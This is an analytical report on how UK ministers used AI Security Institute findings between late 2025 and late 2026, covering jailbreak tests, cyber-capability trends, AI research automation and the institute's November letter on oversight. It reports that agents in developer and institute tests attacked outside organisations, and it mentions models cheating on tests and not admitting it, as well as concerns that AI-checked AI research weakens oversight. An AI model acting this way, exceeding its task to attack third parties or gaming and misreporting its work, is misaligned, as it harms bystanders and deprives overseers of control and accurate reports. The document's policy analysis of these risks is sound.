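In its press release of 18 December 2025, the UK government put the findings on safeguards first. It wrote that protections were improving and that "huge strides are being made". It presented the roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to jailbreak a model as a change "between model generations", although AISI had compared only two models on one subject, biological misuse. The government acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies.

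It said that the length of some cyber tasks was doubling, which was more precise than the claim in AISI's own summary that "performance" was doubling.

The government's boldest claim was that models were helping non-experts succeed at biology and chemistry laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". AISI had published no success rates from its laboratory studies that would let readers check this.

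The government also said that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a forecast nor an assessment of the real-world risks AI posed at the time. It added that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said the report showed how seriously Britain took responsible AI, which he said meant working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people used a system. He was defending voluntary cooperation, and the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic had described three months earlier give that policy some support. But AISI's tests alone could not show that cooperation worked better than a legal requirement would have.

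AISI said in a factsheet published the same day that the government would use the report's findings to inform policy, its work with developers, and its contact with national security bodies and other countries. It also claimed that the work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". Companies may well consider AISI's results, but there is no documented case of one delaying or limiting a release because of them.

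AISI listed the tests alongside the government's regulatory approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI according to how people use it. The factsheet contrasted this with "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". The report's evidence on safeguards fits that contrast rather poorly, because a weak safeguard is part of the model and affects anyone who uses it, while existing regulators each oversee particular kinds of organisation, such as banks or hospitals.

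techUK, the technology industry's trade association, gave its members a fuller account than the government's press release did. Its *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber-attacks and were unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions. techUK also noted that more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards.

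### Access as an argument

In early 2026 ministers' answers to Parliament were more general. In March, Narayan answered a written question about preparations for a loss of control over AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that many experts took the possibility seriously, as AISI had in the Trends Report, and pointed to the institute's research. In another answer that day, he wrote that collaboration with industry and allies had "improved AI model security". This probably refers at least partly to the fixes that followed AISI's jailbreaks, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures for how much those fixes helped.

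When an MP asked in May how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan pointed first to AISI, as expertise inside government, and then to an industry of private firms that check AI systems and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief.

On 16 June, a minister told the Lords that no government took AI security more seriously than the UK's, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As evidence, the minister said that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance. The minister did not name any of those risks.

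Early access is an achievement, because AISI cannot report a model's dangers before release without it. But access alone does not show what the testers found or whether the company changed anything. Access can also stop, as it did for 17 days that autumn.

By August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had attacked outside organisations, reporters were asking Narayan whether voluntary testing was enough. He told Reuters that he would consider regulation to compel testing if it became the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He did not want to end up "obsessing only with the mechanism". His main argument for the existing system, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, was that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

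### A doubling time before Parliament

A month later, Narayan made his most exact use of an AISI result in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to MPs of 7 September (Narayan, 2026). Citing tests that AISI had published in May, he wrote that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could "reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models substantially exceeded that trend.

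Narayan's claim is accurate, except that it rounds AISI's 4.7 months up to five. "Reliably" is a reasonable word for an 80% success rate. Narayan also limited the claim to cyber tasks and gave the starting date, both of which matter because the longer trend was slower.

The claim leaves out the token limit, the lack of defenders in the tasks, and AISI's warning that the newest results might be an isolated jump. AISI had found faster progress with larger token budgets, so a minister who wanted to alarm Parliament could have cited a more dramatic result.

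In the same statement, Narayan cited incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and "the AI Security Institute itself". He said that in each case people gave an agent a task and the agent alone decided how to carry it out. His description only partly fits AISI's incident, because AISI had accepted some of the blame for how it set up the test.

Narayan concluded that Britain's ability to understand, secure and control AI had to advance along with the models. The doubling time supports this conclusion well, but it is weaker support for any particular policy, because rapid progress could justify a larger institute, a new law or both.

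### The same findings on both sides

The argument for voluntary testing starts with the results AISI has already obtained. Companies gave it unreleased models though no law required it, and OpenAI also let AISI's testers see how its safeguards were working. A law might secure access to models but not this kind of help, because companies might provide only what the law required.

The findings also include some successes for cooperation. Companies fixed weaknesses that AISI reported, and one newer model took hours to jailbreak instead of minutes. Supporters of cooperation can add that no country has shown how a law could make a model immune to jailbreaks. If a law had required immunity, every system AISI had tested by December 2025 would have failed.

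People who favour legislation can cite the same jailbreak results. If protection depends mostly on a developer's effort, a voluntary system lets the companies that make the least effort continue. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 without AISI confirming that the final safeguards worked. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a power to halt a release among the gaps in British policy.

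Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) discusses AISI's study of cheating by AI models alongside the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that rapid progress and apparent cheating had fuelled calls from industry, academics and policymakers for developers to slow down. It also reports AISI's concern that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve, though AISI saw no clear link in the published tests between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

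Another dispute is about when the state should step in. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Narayan defended adapting regulation over time, through bodies such as the Regulatory Innovation Office. Baroness Chakrabarti replied that several witnesses thought the best way to prevent human rights harms was to manage risk "upstream", while companies were designing and developing a system, and asked how Britain did that. Regulation at the point of use begins only after a model is available. AISI's tests before release are probably the nearest Britain comes to managing risk upstream, at least for frontier models, but a company can decline them.

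In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a new AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes the committee's reason as the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights" by AI. Human rights are a broader subject than AISI's published tests, which provide little evidence about discrimination or privacy, so the committee's call does not depend on the test results.

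Much of this disagreement is about what a law would do. If it only guaranteed access, AISI would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. The interruption in autumn 2026 is good evidence that this dependence matters, although a British law might not overcome an American government's objection. If the law also allowed officials to stop a release, they would need to decide which results were bad enough to justify doing so. AISI has not published such thresholds, so its findings show that the best models are becoming more dangerous in some respects, but not where a legal limit should be.

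*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. AISI supplies evidence to a government that might pass a law binding AI companies, and it needs those companies' cooperation.

### The plans of 12 October 2026

Narayan was already in the Cabinet when he gave his first major speech on AI risk. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had appointed him Britain's first Minister for AI on 20 July and then set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to PCR's *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI* (2026).

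Narayan (2026) argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. He began with the factory inspectors whom Britain first appointed in 1833, saying that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He called AISI "a brilliant part of the British state".

The comparison also supports his opponents, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce. AISI has experts, but no law lets it demand a model or stop a release, though Narayan did promise to "legislate wherever necessary".

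In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) wrote that AISI's work had "demonstrated why independent scrutiny matters". He gave the size of AISI's staff and confirmed that it was testing new models, but he cited no test results. He reported instead that government staff in two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and he announced an urgent extension of that work.

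Two of his other plans were closer to AISI's findings:

- The government was working with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- It was considering how to strengthen the rules around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Possible changes included identifying and reporting near misses and making sure that officials could learn from AI incidents.

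The government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread further than the emergencies the government normally prepares for. It also named loss of control as a risk that the bill and the wider rules might address.

Some coverage made the plans sound firmer than they were. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that there "will" be amendments to the bill, but Narayan had told Parliament only that the government was considering changes. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that the official wording was tentative. She said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

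Polo also warned that a reporting duty might cover only the operators of essential services and not the AI companies. In AISI's own incident, its agents targeted an open-source software project, which is not an essential service like a hospital or a water company. Neither AISI nor Anthropic would have had to report that attack under such a duty. Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations often discover such incidents months later, so reporting would help only if they also monitored their agents as they ran.

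Others wanted fewer or different laws. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed regulation. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login software, wanted the government to consider a "kill switch" for rogue agents as part of the bill. Mondaq reported that the government had recently rejected that idea, and argued that a switch would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it.

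### Which measures followed from a finding

The table shows only the connections visible in public. Ministers may cite a finding to support a policy they chose for other reasons, and some findings may shape policy without being mentioned publicly. AISI says its results feed into its daily contact with national security officials, which outsiders cannot see.

| Measure | Reason the government gave | Connection to AISI's findings |
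|---|---|---|
| AISI's programme on society's resilience, May 2024 | Many risks depend on how people deploy a model | A limit of the tests, not a result |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge and £90 million for smaller firms, April 2026 | Advances in frontier AI and a rise in serious cyber incidents | Plausible because of the timing |
| Plans for incidents involving AI agents, October 2026 | Agents increasingly act beyond their instructions | AISI's July incident was one of several that Narayan had cited |
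| Possible changes to the cyber bill's rules, October 2026 | The speed of AI progress | Narayan had cited the May doubling time five weeks earlier |
| Wider use of AI to find flaws in government systems, October 2026 | Two successful pilots | None stated |
| An extra £120 million for AISI, October 2026 | Cyber, biological and other threats from AI | Pays for the institute, but not in response to a particular result |

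It is hard to tell whether AISI's findings influenced the April measures. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* linked the measures to "a series of significant advancements in frontier AI". AISI had reported that month that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a whole simulated attack, and ministers would certainly have known about it. But the number of nationally significant cyber incidents had also more than doubled in 2025. The pledge asked firms to make security a board responsibility, join a free warning service and require basic security certificates from their suppliers. These steps would have been sensible without AISI's result.

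The plans for AI agents have the strongest link to AISI's findings. When Narayan announced them, he referred to his September statement, which had named AISI's incident. But the government could have reached the same decision without AISI, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own. At the October press conference, Narayan used a different example, an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website. He said a breach of Britain's own defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

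The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the same summer's incidents by calling for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in the *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. AISI's agents had been active for about three days before its staff noticed, so the advice applied to the government's own testers as much as to the companies.

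The extra money for AISI came just before the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is nearly twice the institute's annual funding of about £66 million. Ministers evidently valued the institute's work, but the funding doesn't show that they acted on its findings.

### The promised AI bill

Keir Starmer's Labour government had promised comprehensive AI legislation but never produced a bill. Mondaq found no progress under Burnham either and reported frustration among peers. In October 2026, the cyber bill was the government's main means of introducing new rules on AI risk. It would protect essential services but would not set general duties for developers of frontier models.

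In September the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel had introduced a much stronger proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development and use of any AI system able to seriously damage British security by neutralising, evading or subverting the human authorities responsible for it. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system.

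Officials applying that definition would need evidence of what a model could do. AISI's tests of self-replication and network attacks cover some of the relevant abilities, but none measures whether a system could overcome a state's authorities. AISI might therefore have to develop new tests before anyone could enforce the ban.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq thought this one unlikely to get much further without government support. In October, the government's position was that it would legislate if necessary, and no frontier AI bill was before Parliament. A month later, the directors of AISI, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister.

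## The November 2026 letter to the prime minister

In a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, De Zoete and Burnikell warned about AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. Burnham asked AISI to publish it the next day, and AISI released its technical primer on the subject alongside it. Their main argument relied heavily on figures from the companies whose AI systems AISI tests.

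### A warning with a hedge

The directors warned that AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to oversee and control it if development stayed on its current course. They said they believed this but "remain highly uncertain", and added that significant harm could result. Burnham read this conclusion to MPs, The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

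The words "could" and "highly uncertain" make this a tentative claim about what is possible. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter in some detail, reports that the directors thought automation might considerably speed up AI progress as early as 2027. They acknowledged that they did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be.

They were more definite about the present, writing that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also said that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary, they added that no known method fully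 ensures models act as their developers intend.

AISI had good reasons to doubt that safety techniques would work, although a lack of evidence that they work does not show that they will fail. It had jailbroken every system whose safeguards it had reported on, and an agent in one of its own tests had attacked a real software project that July.

### Whose figures the letter used

The letter drew on three years of AISI's tests and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. AISI's measurements show that models are becoming more capable, especially at hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks as the research behind the prime minister's warning. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range and wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest that this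 acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

However, a model's skill at hacking does not show how much it speeds up AI research, and AISI's published autonomy tests provide little evidence on this either. Most of the letter's evidence about faster AI research came from the companies. The table gives the main figures as Inc. Russia reports them.

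| Company figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Tasks in which Claude did most of the work under a person's supervision | How important or difficult the tasks were |
| More than 90% of Anthropic's research work involved substantial use of AI | Any work in which AI played a large part | Who made the important decisions |
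| Each OpenAI researcher managed almost six eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year | The amount of work agents did | How much of the work was useful |
| OpenAI's agent use cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay in September 2026 | Agents at the prices customers pay, and pay without share awards | OpenAI's real costs and its researchers' full pay |

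Both companies reported on themselves, and AISI acknowledged that many of the figures were developers' internal estimates. Anthropic had noted in September that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a company might want to impress investors with high figures or reassure regulators with low ones.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in Claude's abilities, because a task counts only if Claude does most of the work. A small change in Claude's contribution to a typical task, from 45% to 55%, would move that task from "assisted" to "led". AI was already involved in more than 90% of the work, so many tasks could have been close to that threshold. The increase is still too large to dismiss, but Claude's usefulness may have grown much less over those six months than the share of tasks it led.

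OpenAI's figures on agent work have a different weakness, which is that they measure use rather than results. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) lists agent use and its cost relative to human labour as *inputs* to research, and code changes and experiments as *outputs*. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds to the inputs but may produce nothing. The cost comparison also leaves out results. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent time in a day, which shows how much they rely on agents but not what they got for the money.

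### From automation to faster progress

Automating AI research could create a feedback loop. AISI explained in its primer that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. But it wrote that people still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic had not found any model developed entirely by AI.

More automation does not necessarily make progress much faster, because the slowest part of the work limits the overall pace. Suppose coding takes half the time on a project and agents make the coding ten times as fast. The project would then take 55% as long, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

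OpenAI had made the same point about its own figures in September. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the post warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with OpenAI's measures of coding and experiments.

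AISI's letter gave three reasons why progress might slow down:

- Computing power is scarce, and a researcher with many agents still has to wait for chips to run the experiments.
- Developers may run short of new training data.
- Models cannot reliably interpret ambiguous results by themselves, so people have to decide what an unclear experiment means.

The agents' performance in OpenAI's November results also varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to *inference*, the running of a trained model. If researchers need both kinds of work, the tasks that agents fail at will delay the rest.

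The best outside evidence that progress has sped up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also saw no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

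Anthropic had reported in September finding no sustained twofold acceleration. This does not necessarily contradict METR's estimate, whose interval includes speeds well below double. METR also published later, and a burst of fast progress may not be sustained. Together, the findings make some acceleration likely but leave its size uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. Mowshowitz writes that METR said most of it was "probably" due to AI's work on research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that METR attributed almost all of it to AI. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence, so readers cannot settle the question themselves.

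Linch argues that if overall progress doubled, AI would have more than doubled the speed of research work, because AI assistance does not by itself provide more chips or data, and new ideas become harder to find. That follows if AI caused the whole acceleration, but if a company also got more chips during the same period, they may have caused some of it.

Whether the loop would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether the *returns to software research*, *r*, are greater or less than one. If *r* is one, doubling the total research effort to date doubles the performance of AI software. In a simple model where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

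If *r* were 2 and the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If *r* were 0.5, they would take 24 and 48 months. The feedback loop could therefore speed up or slow down, depending on *r*. Eth and Davidson also discuss two limits that this calculation leaves out: the need for more computing power and the time it takes to train a new model.

AISI's "highly uncertain" is a fair description of the expert evidence. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that put the possible increase in the pace of progress at anywhere from 2 to 20 times. Experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how far automation could go. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the workshop by the American policy institute CSET, traces the disagreement to their underlying assumptions.

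### From faster progress to weaker checking

AISI's argument about oversight applies even without full automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do some of the checking. An error those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

OpenAI's figures show why this is plausible. If a researcher needed two hours to check each eight-hour day of agent work, checking half a day's work would take one hour, while checking six days' work would take 12 hours, longer than most people's working day. In the second case, the researcher would have to check less carefully, use an AI reviewer or leave some agents idle.

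An AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model probably share more mistakes than a model and a person would.

Checking might keep up, partly because software can test some results automatically and people do not need to read every line of code to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety and help defend against dangerous agents. It also wrote that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A company that finds it cannot check the work properly could slow down, though it might fall behind competitors.

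This part of the argument has the least direct evidence. The figures on agent work show that there is more to check, but not how many errors now go undetected. AISI's tests offer some support, since newer systems were harder to monitor and models did not reliably admit to cheating. But neither result measures how well people at AI companies review AI research.

According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. This secrecy makes outside checking even harder, because governments and independent researchers may learn what the models can do long after the companies have started using them to build the next ones.

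### What Burnham did with it

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) calls guardrails:

- People should keep control of AI, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
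- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is due on 27–28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is a long wait if AI progress could speed up in 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world needed to move faster, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

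He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary drafts on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risk. AISI said in the letter that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, a gap the standards would address.

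The first three principles closely match the letter's concerns about control, secrecy and outside checks. None of the four limits how fast companies automate their research, although speed is central to AISI's argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in a November essay, proposing principles for legislation that, IBTimes UK reports, included measures to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

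Burnham's domestic measures dealt mostly with cyber-attacks. The week before, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered reviews of the incident and of every department's cyber defences. The government also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

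The attack was a good reason to review the defences, but it is not evidence for the letter's main argument. People can use existing AI tools to attack a ministry whether or not AI is speeding up AI research. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times wrote that there had been more attacks, but the rise in reports may be partly because organisations had become better at recognising and reporting them.

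### From "highly uncertain" to "tipping point"

In September, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His language was much stronger in November, when he told the Liaison Committee that the world was "at the tipping point" and that AI could become a technology that did significant harm. But he also read out AISI's conclusion, including its hedge, and said that it was not "all doom" and he did not want to be alarmist.

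His office was less careful in its announcement. It warned of a "dangerous tipping point" and did not repeat that AISI was highly uncertain, though it said AISI would publish the letter that afternoon. "Tipping point" suggests a threshold beyond which change is hard to stop. AISI's evidence shows a trend that might lead to such a threshold, but does not show where it is.

The announcement also described recursive self-improvement as systems that "could build themselves without human control". AISI defined it as development without human *intervention*, which is not quite the same. A company could let an AI system develop its successor without human help and still be able to stop it. People could also lose control of a system they had built entirely themselves.

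Press reports varied more widely. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) first said that AI was "in danger of speeding beyond human control", then that AISI believed this could happen but was "not certain", which expresses less doubt than "highly uncertain". In *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), bdnews24 presented a version of the conclusion as Burnham's own words and left out the uncertainty. ITPro warned in its headline that AI could soon "operate" without human control, whereas the letter was about whether oversight could keep up with AI's development.

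### Calls for stronger action

Stuart Harvey, who runs Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need AI companies' permission to see how they work. He wanted the government to find out what data goes into their models and to consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Burnham had only asked the companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing. A legal condition would be harder to ignore, but a company could withdraw its models from Britain rather than comply.

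Some researchers thought AI development should slow down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures given earlier that month, Paul Christiano (2026) argued that AI capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI automated AI research. Christiano, a former head of safety at AISI's American counterpart and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thought developers should probably slow down now, until they had the security and risk management to stop later if necessary. He was speaking for himself and was far more confident than AISI about how soon the acceleration would come.

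AP contrasted Burnham's warning with President Donald Trump's emphasis on winning the AI race against China, and with his claim in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The United States is a G20 member and home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a Manchester Compact without its support would have little influence over the companies whose figures had prompted much of the letter.
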